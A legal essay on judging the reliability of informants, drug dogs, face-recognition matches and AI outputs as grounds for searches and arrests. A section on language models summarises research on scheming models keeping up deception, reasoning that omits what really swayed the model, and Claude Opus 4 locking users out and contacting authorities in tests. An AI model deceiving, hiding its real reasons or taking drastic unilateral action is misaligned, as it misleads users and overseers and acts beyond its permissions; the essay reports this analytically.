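Goldberg argues that courts should require measured accuracy rates whenever the police use a tool to do something they can't do themselves, such as smell cocaine or match a fingerprint. She prefers hit rates from the field, recorded separately for each officer, and would count every empty search as a wrong alert. Judges would compare the rate with a fixed minimum slightly below 50%. She would not require a track record for informants, because she thinks officers can judge people from experience. That exception is too generous, because in half of the San Diego affidavits with an unnamed informant, the officer didn't know the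 informant.

Judges already make this kind of comparison, using their own thresholds. According to Goldberg, one federal appeals court considered a dog whose record suggested a 58% chance of finding drugs, and said that would be enough if it had to name a figure. Another accepted 55%. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog, reports that Judge Danny Boggs put the threshold at around 5% to 10%. By that standard, Bandit's alerts, which are right one time in 21 (about 4.8%), would nearly be enough.

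The law professor Max Minzner would go further and have officers report how often their own searches succeed. Goldberg thinks such records would be useful but should not be compulsory, because officers might stop acting on sound instincts in close cases. Minzner answers the objection that judges are bad at statistics by arguing that magistrates handle many applications and can learn from them. But they can learn only if they hear what the searches found, and in San Diego that information often went to a different judge.

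Judges and police do get the numbers wrong. Goldberg describes a Florida dog named Dusty that had alerted 57 times, 25 of them leading to nothing. An investigator testified that Dusty was wrong almost 30% of the time, but he had divided the 25 by all 89 sniffs, including 32 in which Dusty never alerted. The correct error rate is 44% (25 of 57 alerts), which means a hit rate of 56%, but the appeals court worked with an "alleged 70% accuracy rate". The mistake is a good reason for courts to insist on one method of calculation, but not to do without figures, since it came to light only because someone had kept a log.

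Kerr, also a law professor, objects that officers writing an affidavit describe the investigative steps that worked, usually leave out the ones that turned up nothing, and never explain what they chose not to try. The law forbids them to deliberately or recklessly omit evidence that would have defeated probable cause, but the person searched seldom finds out.

Kerr imagines that police want to search one Harvard dormitory room and offer only a sound study showing that 60% of the rooms contain marijuana. Most people feel uneasy about this, and Kerr thinks they are right to, because the police might know more about this room or be able to find out more. Undercover officers might already have linked half of the rooms to drugs, but not this one. If 90% of the linked rooms contained marijuana, only 30% of the rest would. Or the police might own a cheap and accurate marijuana detector and not have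 used it at this door. Under a vague standard, a judge can act on the feeling that something is missing. Kerr fears that a judge with a numerical threshold would just compare the 60% with it and sign the warrant.

He supports this with the taxi puzzle, which he takes to show that a prominent number distracts people from everything else. But the puzzle is as much evidence against his view as for it. People get it wrong because they use the witness's accuracy rate and neglect the base rate, and intuition alone doesn't lead them to 41%. A judge who is given a hit rate from similar cases doesn't face that problem. Goldberg adds that intuition can also favour the police, as when a judge assumes that dogs are almost never wrong.

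### The locker that Moose picked

Goldberg opens her argument with *United States v. Cook* (1990). During a training exercise at a storage facility, a drug dog named Moose alerted to a locker where the police had not planted any drugs. The police got the renter's name, found that the renter had earlier drug convictions, and applied for a warrant based only on the alert and the convictions.

Goldberg would want Moose's hit rate. But the usual hit rate, measured on patrol, would be misleading here, because officers on patrol mostly fetch a dog when they already suspect someone, and nobody had suspected this renter. If Moose was as accurate as the source in the table and 1% of lockers contained drugs, the alert had a 15% chance of being right.

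The convictions are separate evidence because the police learned of them only after the alert, so the convictions could not have influenced Moose or his handler. If such convictions were five times as common among people who store drugs as among other renters, the odds would rise from 18:99 to 90:99, or a 48% chance. That is almost exactly Goldberg's threshold. Under Boggs's threshold, the police had enough evidence before they looked up the renter's name.

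These inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If only half as many lockers contained drugs, the chance would drop to 31%. Because the base rate is so uncertain, it would be absurd to grant the warrant at 49% and refuse it at 47%, and this is the best argument against a fixed minimum. But the calculation does show that the judge most needs to find out how often Moose alerts to lockers that nobody suspects.

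Kerr's argument gives a judge reason to ask what the affidavit left out. Moose may have alerted to five other lockers where the police had planted nothing. If so, he was probably alerting too readily that day, and a judge who read an affidavit about only one locker would not know. The police could also have brought a second dog, and if they didn't, the judge might wonder why.

Goldberg's hit rate would not answer either question. A vague standard wouldn't either, because a trained dog and a renter with drug convictions are persuasive, and a judge who never hears about the other five alerts has no particular reason to feel uneasy. Goldberg therefore has the stronger argument in this case about requiring the numbers, but Kerr supplies a necessary addition. The police should have to report every unexpected alert in the exercise, including those they didn't follow up.

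### Can a statistic about a group justify searching one person?

Unlike Moose, who picked out one locker, the study of Harvard rooms did not single out any room, and many lawyers think that such evidence can never be enough for probable cause. As Maclin puts it in *The Pringle Case's New Notion of Probable Cause*, the usual rule is that probable cause must be "particularized with respect to that person". Courts call this individualised suspicion.

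Maclin was criticising *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), in which police found cocaine in the armrest of a car with three men in it and arrested all three. According to Crespo, the justices asked at oral argument whether police could arrest everyone if only one of two, three or ten people was guilty. The government's lawyer declined to give a minimum percentage but thought a one-in-four chance was "probably" enough. The Court upheld the arrest without choosing a number, reasoning that all three men might have been involved.

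Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, considers a much stronger statistic: a computer model that is right 80% of the time predicts that a car stopped for rolling through a stoplight is carrying drugs. Berman argues that the prediction would not justify a search, and that no level of accuracy would. She considers accuracy necessary but thinks that individualised suspicion also protects human dignity, personal autonomy and fair procedure. For example, if the model relies on the age of the driver's car and the neighbourhood where she lives, she can't avoid a search by obeying the law, and she has no action of her own to explain to the officer.

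The standard reply is that all evidence is statistical. The law professor Ronald Bacigal, quoted by Crespo, says that statistics differ from other evidence only in making the uncertainty explicit. Bambauer's defence of drug dogs rests on the same point. Few people complain that a dog's alert is too general, but the alert also puts a car into a group. The group is all the cars this dog alerts to, and some fraction of them contain drugs.

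Crespo thinks that people who object to group statistics mostly object to the number of innocent people affected. He imagines an anonymous survey of a school's 100 pupils. If it showed that 20 were carrying cocaine, many people would oppose searching everyone, but some of them would change their minds if it showed 98. He also imagines a power company that can tell from electricity use that residents are growing marijuana in half the homes in a building. The chance of finding marijuana in each home is 50% however many homes there are, but some people would let police search both flats in a two-flat house, fewer would let them search a block of 400, and almost nobody would let them search all of Brooklyn.

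He is right that "individualised" can't just mean "not statistical", but there is an important difference between Moose's alert and the school survey. Moose would probably not have alerted if the renter had never kept drugs in the locker, whereas the survey would still put a pupil's chance of having cocaine at 98% even if he had never touched it. The legal scholars David Enoch and Talia Fisher call the property that the survey lacks "sensitivity", though as Crespo notes, they don't think lacking it is enough reason to reject accurate statistics.

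Sensitivity matters in practice to innocent people because a reliable dog will usually pass by a clean locker, whereas an innocent pupil in the suspect group will still be in it next week. A model like Berman's could be of either kind. If it uses a scan of the car that drugs would alter, it works much like a dog, and her objection is hard to sustain at 80% accuracy. Her objection is strong if the model uses the driver's address, because the same innocent drivers could then be searched repeatedly, even at 80% accuracy.

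A purely statistical view is hardest to accept when it involves race. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that border officers could not stop a car merely because the people in it looked Mexican. It cited figures showing that between 8.5% and 20.4% of people of Mexican origin in the border states were registered as aliens. Crespo reads this as a ruling that the correlation was too weak, which would imply that a stronger one might have justified the stop. He avoids that conclusion by saying there are other reasons to restrict racial profiling, however accurate it is. That is sensible, but it means accuracy alone doesn't make a search acceptable, which is part of Berman's point.

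### Different methods for different sources

Crespo proposes that courts stop judging all evidence by one method. He calls a claim a "thin script" if it rests on one fact, or very few, of a kind that comes up repeatedly, such as a dog's alert, a fingerprint match or a profile of drug couriers. Because these claims recur, someone can measure how often they prove right, and Crespo thinks judges should demand that rate. If the police don't have it, a judge could estimate it from other data, give them a deadline to produce it or refuse to accept the claim.

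A "narrative mosaic" is a story made of many specific details, like Detective Mader's account of the Gateses' trip to Florida. No two are alike, so the judge has no similar cases to count and must decide whether the story is coherent. When a witness says she saw the crime herself, the judge doesn't need to infer anything and only has to decide whether to believe her. Some cases combine a script with a story and need both methods.

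The scheme explains why the argument over numbers has been so hard to settle. Goldberg's examples are mostly dogs and devices, for which rates are available, while Kerr's trust in a judge's feel for a case makes most sense for stories. Crespo suspects that the Supreme Court refused to require field records in *Harris* because it would then have had to set a minimum hit rate, and it feared having to apply that rate to every kind of case. Under Crespo's approach, the Court would not have to apply one rate to every kind of case.

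In *Probabilistic Presumptions in Fourth Amendment Decision-Making*, Kahn-Fogel (2021) thinks that Crespo overstates the importance of quantitative analysis. He prefers presumptions that a defendant can rebut, like the one in *Harris*. He examined every federal trial court decision that applied *Harris* up to May 2020 and found that judges had often treated the presumption as rebuttable, rather than treating a trained dog's alert as always sufficient. This somewhat eases Phipps's worry that courts will accept any certificate. But whether certified dogs deserve the presumption still depends on their accuracy rate.

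An AI face match is plainly a thin script, so a judge should ask how often such matches are correct in searches like this one. A language model's summary of a suspect's messages is harder to classify. It reads like a mosaic, but the coherence a judge might naturally look for doesn't show that the summary is accurate, because the model can produce a coherent account of a conversation that never took place. The only way to check the summary's accuracy is to compare it with the messages.

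## Is an AI system more like an informant or a dog?

Lawyers began comparing software with older sources soon after police in California started using programs that predict where crimes will happen. One Friday afternoon in July 2011, a program in Santa Cruz forecast a high probability of car burglaries in a downtown parking garage, and officers waiting there saw two women peering into car windows (Charleston City Paper, *predictive policing arrives in charleston*, 2012). One had outstanding warrants, and the other was carrying illegal drugs.

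### Crime forecasts as tips

Peering into parked cars is arguably not enough to justify a police stop. Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, asked whether a crime forecast changes that. He compared forecasts with three things courts already count towards reasonable suspicion: an informant's tip, a police profile and an officer's testimony that a place is a "high-crime area". He concluded that judges would count a forecast too, but that it would never be enough alone, so an officer would still have to see something suspicious. The Santa Cruz arrests may not have depended on the forecast. A local newspaper that Ferguson cites argued that officers had first stopped the women for breaking a rule against trespassing in parking lots.

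*Policing by Numbers* (Joh, 2014) suggested that software might deserve more weight than an anonymous caller, because someone can check its data and assumptions. *Will Big Data Change How Police Do Their Job?*, also by Joh, added that a tipster may have a grudge, while software has none. The letter about Sue and Lance Gates may be an example. According to a story Joh repeats, its writer was Sue's hairdresser, who was annoyed by her boasting. If that is true, a judge who considered only the writer's motive would have rejected an accurate tip.

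Software without a motive can still pass on bad data. The Memphis police department, whose forecasting program IBM held up as a model, discovered 79,000 memos that officers had written between 2006 and 2011. It checked 20,000 and found that one in 15 should have been a full crime report. If the rest were similar, more than 5,000 crimes were missing from the reports. Joh was more worried about programs that learn from arrests, since arrests partly reflect where police choose to look, and police may then follow the forecast back to the same streets. She also warned that an officer who has been told to expect burglars may "see" suspicious behaviour where there is none. The handlers in the church experiment, who reported alerts beside red paper, had a similar problem.

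Arcila (2014), replying to Ferguson, suggested that people may be better off overall if forecasts play no part in deciding who is suspicious. For forecasts about places, he has a good case. In one of Ferguson's examples, a man stands outside a house with an empty duffel bag at 1:30 on a Tuesday, and the officer knows there is a 15% chance that someone will attempt a burglary on that block between one and two o'clock. That forecast applies equally to anyone there during the hour, including the postman. If 30 people pass the house in that hour and at most one is a burglar, the average chance for each is 0.5%, so almost all the suspicion has to come from the bag.

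Software that picks out people is harder to dismiss. Ferguson's later article, *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), discussed future programs that would identify suspects from stored information before any officer had seen them do anything. In *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment* (2015), Joh reviewed it together with Michael Rich's article on the same subject. She wrote that such programs were not yet part of ordinary policing, but that both men expected them soon.

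### Rich's three comparisons

Rich's article, *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), is about programs that learn from government data which combinations of facts tend to go with crime, and then flag people who fit. Each fact may be innocent by itself. Rich starts from the premise that people had always been the ones to decide whether known facts add up to suspicion. He doesn't think a flag can be enough on its own, because a program uses only the kinds of information its designers gave it, while an officer can always take in something new, as one did when he recognised the baker posting his Friday cakes.

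To decide how much a flag should add to other evidence, Rich compares it with three sources that courts already know how to handle. The first is the police profile, a list of traits that officers associate with a type of offender. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents at Honolulu airport stopped Andrew Sokolow, who had spent more than 20 hours in the air for a stay of about 48 hours in Miami. He had paid $2,100 for his tickets in $20 bills, checked no luggage, seemed nervous and appeared to be using a false name. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because those facts were suspicious when taken together, and it did not think it mattered that they also fitted the agents' profile of a drug courier.

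A judge can set a profile aside in this way because its traits are few and their connection with crime is supposed to be obvious. If a judge set aside the statistics behind a software flag, nothing would be left to support suspicion, because the individual facts may look harmless and the flag is useful only for a correlation that no officer would have noticed. Rich therefore rejects the comparison.

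He also rejects the comparison to an informant. An informant reports facts, such as where the heroin is, and the judge decides what follows from them. A suspicion algorithm supplies the conclusion itself, so the usual questions about a tip fit it poorly. A program that scores people has no reason to lie, but its scores can still be wrong. Its basis of knowledge is records about the suspect and many other people rather than anything it observed, and possibly nobody can say which of those records produced the flag.

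Corroboration is the hardest part of the informant standard to apply to an AI system. Agent Marsh could check Hereford's tip because Hereford had described the shoes, the bag and the walk. A flag with no supporting details gives police nothing similar to check. They can confirm the flagged man's name and address, but that shows only that the file was up to date, just as the plaid shirt showed only that the caller meant J.L.

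Rich finds the dog the most useful comparison. Like software, a dog supplies a conclusion without the facts behind it, and courts give weight to its alert because of its track record. A judge could ask the same questions about software: how it did in tests, what happened when police used it, and whether anything was unusual this time. But Rich collects criticism of *Harris* for giving judges too little guidance on how to ask them. Software creates a risk of double counting, since a judge may weigh a criminal record that the software has already used. That risk is much smaller with a dog, which can't know the driver's record, though its handler may have taken it into account. A flag may also be less sensitive than Moose's alert to whether a man has drugs today, because his travel and purchases can look the same either way.

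### Must a judge understand the source?

Nobody can explain exactly how a dog recognises cocaine, and the Supreme Court has never required an explanation. If a dog with a good record can still justify a search, it seems arbitrary to refuse software with a better record because nobody can explain how it works. This is the strongest argument for treating software like a dog, and it gets stronger as software improves.

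In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) responds directly to the argument by imagining very good software. His "Contraband Detector" identifies homes that contain illegal weapons, and 80% of the addresses it displays are correct. It uses more than 100 variables, and the police don't know which ones matter in a given case. One day it displays "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", and the officers ask for a warrant, offering the judge only the detector's record.

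An 80% hit rate is better than the 59% San Diego police achieved with unnamed informants, and far above any threshold Goldberg or Judge Boggs would set. Brennan-Marquez would still refuse the warrant. In his view, probable cause requires a plausible account of wrongdoing, one that explains the known facts better than the innocent alternatives do. The police must be able to give that account, and the judge must be able to challenge it.

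Plausible explanations are usually probable too, but he gives examples of each without the other. Evan, a lanky 18-year-old with heart palpitations, reads about Marfan's syndrome, a rare tissue disorder associated with long, thin limbs. Only two or three people in 10,000 have it, so Evan probably doesn't, but it would explain what he has noticed, and he has good reason to call a doctor. In the other example, a home uses ten times the normal amount of electricity, and past records show that 80% of such homes have contained drug factories. A factory is likely, but the police know nothing else that would help them tell whether the cause is a factory, a computer server, or a television left on while the resident is away.

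Brennan-Marquez finds the same idea in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern whose owner they suspected of dealing heroin. They patted down all the customers and found heroin in Ventura Ybarra's cigarette pack. The Court ruled for Ybarra because the police had known nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez thinks the result would have been the same if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's weekday afternoon customers were connected with drugs. Nobody has tested that guess, but most people who would refuse to search the Harvard dormitory room in Kerr's example would probably agree with it.

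According to Brennan-Marquez, a signal from a detection tool, such as a sniffer dog, means either that someone has broken the law or that the tool has gone wrong. The judge compares these explanations by asking whether the tool is generally reliable and whether it worked properly on this occasion. He applies the same reasoning to radar guns. A reading is normally good grounds for stopping a driver for speeding, but an officer should distrust a gun that shows 90 miles an hour for a car stuck behind a tractor.

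This doesn't separate the dog from the Contraband Detector as well as he needs it to. The alert for Apartment 2L also has two possible explanations, a hidden weapon or a mistake, and the detector's record helps show which is more likely. He says in a footnote that a dog's alert typically has no plausible explanation apart from wrongdoing, but that is hard to accept given how many alerts in tests and on patrol have turned up nothing.

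One advantage of the dog is that everyone knows roughly why it alerts, even if nobody can describe the chemistry. Drugs give off a smell, and a trainer has taught the dog to respond to it. A driver can therefore suggest a specific innocent explanation, such as a previous owner who smoked marijuana or a handler who raised his hand, and a judge can look for evidence of it. The tenant of Apartment 2L can't do the same because she doesn't know what she would need to explain.

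On this view, a judge needs to know what a source responds to, but not how it works inside. Some opaque software would pass that test. A program that searches X-ray images of luggage for guns may be as opaque as a dog's nose, but its output depends on the shapes in the bag, and a guard can look at the image. A score built from a hundred personal records fails the test, even if its hit rate is higher.

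Brennan-Marquez has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the dog and is more convincing. Some reasons for suspecting people are forbidden, or at least need special justification, however well they predict crime. If the Contraband Detector counts membership of a political group against the tenant, its 80% record doesn't make that acceptable. He concedes that most decisions about suspicion don't involve such reasons and that, in theory, a machine might make them, but a judge who can't find out which variables mattered can't tell whether this is one of those decisions.

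He takes his distrust of averages too far in discussing *J.L.* He argues that even if police had shown that 60% of anonymous tips in the area were true, they would have had no reason to believe this one. Yet *Harris* lets a judge presume that an alert is reliable because the dog did well in training, which is also an average. The difference is that the training average measured the performance of Aldo, the dog in that case. An average for anonymous callers combines honest witnesses with people with grudges, so it is weak evidence about any one caller. For software, it matters a great deal whether the advertised accuracy figure is more like Aldo's average or the callers' average.

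### Language models that give reasons

Rich and Brennan-Marquez were writing about software that returns a flag or a score. A language model also produces reasons. If a detective asks why a man's messages suggest drug dealing, the model can quote several of them, explain the slang and answer follow-up questions. In 2012 Ferguson imagined an officer who justified a stop by saying the computer had told him to look out for burglars. "How are you going to cross-examine the computer?" he asked Charleston City Paper. A detective can now question a language model, which makes it look much more like the informant Hereford than the dog Aldo.

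Like an informant, a language model can also make false statements, and it writes them in the same confident prose as true ones. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and testing encourage this by rewarding lucky guesses and giving no credit for admitting ignorance, as many school exams do. Models also tend to adapt their answers to what the user seems to believe, much as a dog responds to its handler's cues. If a detective asks where in the messages the suspect arranges the sale, the model may point to a sale that never took place.

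A language model can also deceive outright. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) tested models in staged situations that gave them a reason to act secretly against their developers' or users' wishes. When OpenAI's o1 did so, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. The researchers designed the situations to provoke this, so the figure is no guide to ordinary police work, but it shows that questioning a model may produce more false statements. Veracity, which meant little for a program that scored parcels, therefore matters again for a language model, and it is harder to assess than in a person because a model can say false things without any motive a judge would recognise.

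An AI system's stated reasons may also not be its real ones. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In *Spinelli* the Supreme Court thought that a wealth of detail could show that an informant knew what he was talking about, but a fuller explanation from these models was if anything a bad sign, because reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

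Another Anthropic study that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Its answer, 95, was correct, but the explanation did not describe how it had computed the sum. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, since it had learned to add and to explain addition separately.

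The evaluation organisation METR took a more hopeful view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It pointed out that the hints in such tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints hard enough that models had to work through them step by step, the written reasoning almost always showed that work. This is reassuring for a long calculation, but much less so for the suggestion that a suspect is a dealer, which a model can pick up from a single word in the detective's question. All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. A judge still has no good reason to assume that an explanation is genuine just because it is clear.

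A model's reasons are more useful as pointers to evidence that the detective can check. If the model cites a message of 3 March as arranging a sale, the detective can read that message and put it in the affidavit, and the judge no longer has to trust the model about it. A model's account of its own thinking deserves very little weight. Accurate quotations elsewhere in the summary should also add little to the model's credibility, because nine correct claims about dinner plans do not make a tenth claim, about heroin, any more likely to be true. Justice White made the same point about Apartments 201 and 607.

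### When the company or the model calls the police

Police ask chatbot companies for information, but the companies also send it unprompted. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, its systems send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed the limits of this policy. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not alerted the police because it judged that the activity fell short of its threshold for doing so. After the shooting, it said it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account to the police.

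In tests, models have also contacted the authorities themselves. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour, reports that the model often locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement when testers gave it access to tools such as email, showed it serious wrongdoing by its users and told it to act boldly. In one example, it worked for an invented drug company, came across evidence of faked clinical trial results and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic thought such action might be right in principle but warned that it could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

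*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several models in staged cases of misconduct and found that some reported it far more often than others. Telling a model to act morally made it report more often, while giving it a more complicated task or a detailed workflow made it report less often. Whether a model reports a suspected fraud to the police could therefore depend on a few lines of instructions that somebody wrote for another purpose.

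Courts are generous to citizen informants such as a robbed shopkeeper, and a company that makes these reports has some of the same advantages. The police know where to find it, and it has a record of the whole conversation, which is more reliable than anyone's memory. A court can reasonably accept the company's statement that the account holder's conversation contained certain sentences.

Unlike the shopkeeper, who saw a robbery, the company has seen only words. People type violent things into chatbots when they are writing thrillers, testing the software or venting about a boss, and reviewers who know nothing else about a user can't always tell whether that person meant it. The company's incentives also differ from the shopkeeper's. After Tumbler Ridge, a company that fails to report a future killer can expect terrible publicity, while a needless report mostly harms the user, who finds police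 at the door. Officers should therefore ask for the conversation itself and judge the danger from that and whatever else they can learn about the person.

A report that a model sends by itself deserves less credit still. Nobody can prosecute the model for a false report, and it has no reputation to protect. It can also be fooled by forged documents, as an eyewitness rarely is. Anyone able to put forged invoices in a folder could have an enemy reported for fraud, and the email to the police would sound sincere and include convincing detail. Until someone has checked the documents and identified the person who set up the system, the closest match among the old cases is the caller in *J.L.*, who was also unknown and unaccountable.

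### Where both comparisons fail

Courts assess informants and dogs one at a time. If Hereford had lied, he would have harmed the people he named, but thousands of police officers may use the same software. If a language model regularly misreads a slang word for "cousin" as a word for "supplier", the mistake will turn up in every department that uses the model, and each judge will see one affidavit with no obvious error. A cautious detective who runs the messages through the model again, or has a colleague elsewhere do so, will probably get the same reading and may take it for corroboration. Two informants who agree are at least separate sources, though they may have talked to each other.

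Software can also change without anyone in court noticing. Brennan-Marquez's imaginary detector starts out right 30% of the time and reaches 80% by learning from its results, so its early record describes a different source. Real updates don't necessarily improve performance at every task. Aldo was two years older when he sniffed Harris's truck than when he took his police course, but he was the same dog. A company can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the name, and if an affidavit gives only that name, the judge can't tell which version the accuracy figures belong to.

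Even a fixed version of a language model does many jobs, whereas the only job Aldo did that mattered to a court was to signal the presence of five drugs. In one afternoon, a detective might use the same model to translate a phone call, summarise a year of messages and suggest who wrote an anonymous threat. Its record as a translator is almost no evidence of how well it guesses authorship. Sergeant Connolly's informant had the same defect, since his one earlier report wasn't about guns or drugs, but Justice Marshall could at least see the mismatch. The detective can give a language model a new task by typing a new instruction, and it may be a task that nobody has ever tested.

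## How have courts treated AI outputs as grounds for a stop, search or arrest?

Courts have rarely considered language model outputs as grounds for a stop, search or arrest. In November 2026, an Arizona judge found no probable cause against a drink-driving suspect after learning that an officer had used AI to write the arrest report, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026). Judges have ruled much more often on matches and alarms, especially on face recognition.

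### Sixteen days in jail over a face match

*Vizcay Osorio v. Kilmer*, decided by a federal court in Kentucky in early November 2026, began with a bank's photograph of a man suspected of cheque fraud. According to the complaint, Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the town of Florence, ran the photograph through an undisclosed face recognition tool, which matched it to Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio spent 16 days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

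Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He held that a detective may not delegate the probable cause decision to AI, and compared doing so to relying on a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

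The comparison understates how informative a face match is. The toy's answer is unrelated to the question, whereas a match makes it more likely that the named person is the culprit. In the hypothetical search of a million photographs, any one match had about a 5% chance of being right, which is far too low for an arrest but much better than a name picked at random. Meredith's point better describes the detective, because someone who has no idea how often a tool is right can't tell whether its answer is more informative than the toy's.

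Meredith also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established. The rule here is older than the technology. In *Aguilar*, the Houston officers asked a justice of the peace to accept someone else's conclusion without the facts behind it. Kilmer allegedly accepted such a conclusion himself, from a source that could not have given him the facts even if he had asked.

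The ruling rests entirely on Osorio's allegations, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early must assume the complaint is true. Kilmer may still produce evidence that he had information beyond the match. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it comes from a single federal trial judge.

Osorio's case reached a judge because he sued. Suppression could not help him because there was no trial. Most people in his position never sue, and many may not know that they have a reason to. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition errors. It also cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, in which the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software. The count of 14 is therefore a minimum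 and, like the count of exonerations, is not an error rate.

### The Cleveland murder case

In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, a judge compared a facial recognition match to an anonymous informant's tip. In February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man following another man and shooting him, then running back towards an apartment building. The footage was too poor to identify the gunman, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

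Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the area of number 403 and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional "fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between police agencies. The center ran the stills through software from Clearview AI, whose database consists of photographs gathered from the internet, and reported a "likely match" for Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives then learned that Tolbert was on parole and registered at Apartment 1 of number 403.

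Detective Michael Legg swore in his affidavit that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center, but did not mention face recognition. He also left out the disclaimer in the center's report, which described the results as leads that investigators must independently verify and forbade their use in "any court filing". A judge signed the warrant the same day, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment.

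Judge Richard McMonagle suppressed the evidence in January 2025. News coverage such as Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* presented this as a ruling that a match is like information from an anonymous informant and can't establish probable cause alone. McMonagle was less precise from the bench, and he objected as much to the missing disclosure as to the software. He complained that the judge who issued the warrant had in effect been handed "an anonymous informant", and that it would have raised a red flag if the affidavit had admitted that the source called its own information unreliable.

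The prosecutors had already said they would not present the match to a jury, so the dispute was only about the search. According to The Record, they also said they had no reasonable possibility of prosecuting the case effectively without the gun and the other evidence.

An appeals court reversed McMonagle's ruling in September 2025 without deciding whether a match can justify a warrant. Judge Calabrese wrote in *State v. Tolbert* (2025) that McMonagle had skipped two steps required by *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). First, the defendant must show that the officer made a false statement in the affidavit deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then removes the false statement and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause. The same test covers misleading omissions.

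The other step comes from an Ohio case, *State v. Castagnola* (2015), in which a detective presented his own inference as a fact. The suspect had said he looked up a victim's address in court records. The detective assumed the search was done online, on the suspect's own computer, and didn't tell the judge that this was an assumption. Ohio courts ask how directly such a hidden inference bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it was, since a judge needs to see a long chain of reasoning more than a routine one. McMonagle had made no findings on any of this, so the case went back to the trial court, which suppressed the evidence again. By April 2026 the state had appealed a second time.

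The ACLU's brief in that appeal makes a strong case about the disclosure. The search had returned at least eight photographs, of several people, and the fusion center had called Tolbert only a likely match. The brief compares Legg's wording to that of a Pennsylvania officer who swore that a witness had "recognized" a suspect, when the witness had said only that the man looked an awful lot like the attacker. *Castagnola* also supports the argument, because choosing one face from a list, deciding that it belongs to the man in the shop and concluding that he is the killer is the sort of long chain of inferences that a judge should be able to check.

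The brief's claim that the affidavit contained no independent confirmation is less convincing. Police were already watching number 403 when the software suggested someone registered at that address. Lookalikes in a huge collection of internet photographs could live anywhere, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of eight lived in the building under surveillance. The address supports the identification in the same way as the warehouse pass in the earlier example, because the software did not use it to select Tolbert.

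Tolbert argued that a state database did not list Apartment 1 as his parole address. And the match could identify only the person who went to the shop, so the detectives still had to link that person to the shooting by comparing clothes, build and walk. Despite these doubts, an affidavit that disclosed the search and explained the coincidence would probably have been more persuasive than the one Legg swore.

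### A lead and nothing more

Like Clearview's disclaimer, many police departments' policies treat a face match as an investigative lead and require other evidence before an arrest. Osorio's complaint alleges that Florence had such a policy. Kentucky law, as printed by FindLaw, required a working group to publish a model policy by January 2024 explaining how face recognition results relate to probable cause for arrest. The model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet states that a result does not establish probable cause to arrest or search and "merely serves as an investigative lead".

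The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers local departments a slightly different policy, which says that face recognition does not "by itself" establish probable cause. That wording lets an officer add the match to other evidence, as *Gates* would allow. Under the stricter reading, an officer would use the match only to find a suspect and then build the whole case from other evidence.

State laws divide in the same way. Washington and Maryland forbid police to use a match as the only basis for probable cause. Virginia goes further and bars police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, although a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence.

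Virginia's rule stops a judge from giving the match too much weight, but it also means the judge may never learn why the police became interested in the suspect. An affidavit that begins with "officers identified a suspect" and goes straight to a witness's identification would comply with the rule but omit the most important fact about the witness. Clearview's ban on court filings created the same problem for Legg, whose critics could fault him both for using the result and for not attaching the disclaimer. A better rule would require officers to disclose the match and forbid judges to rely on it alone.

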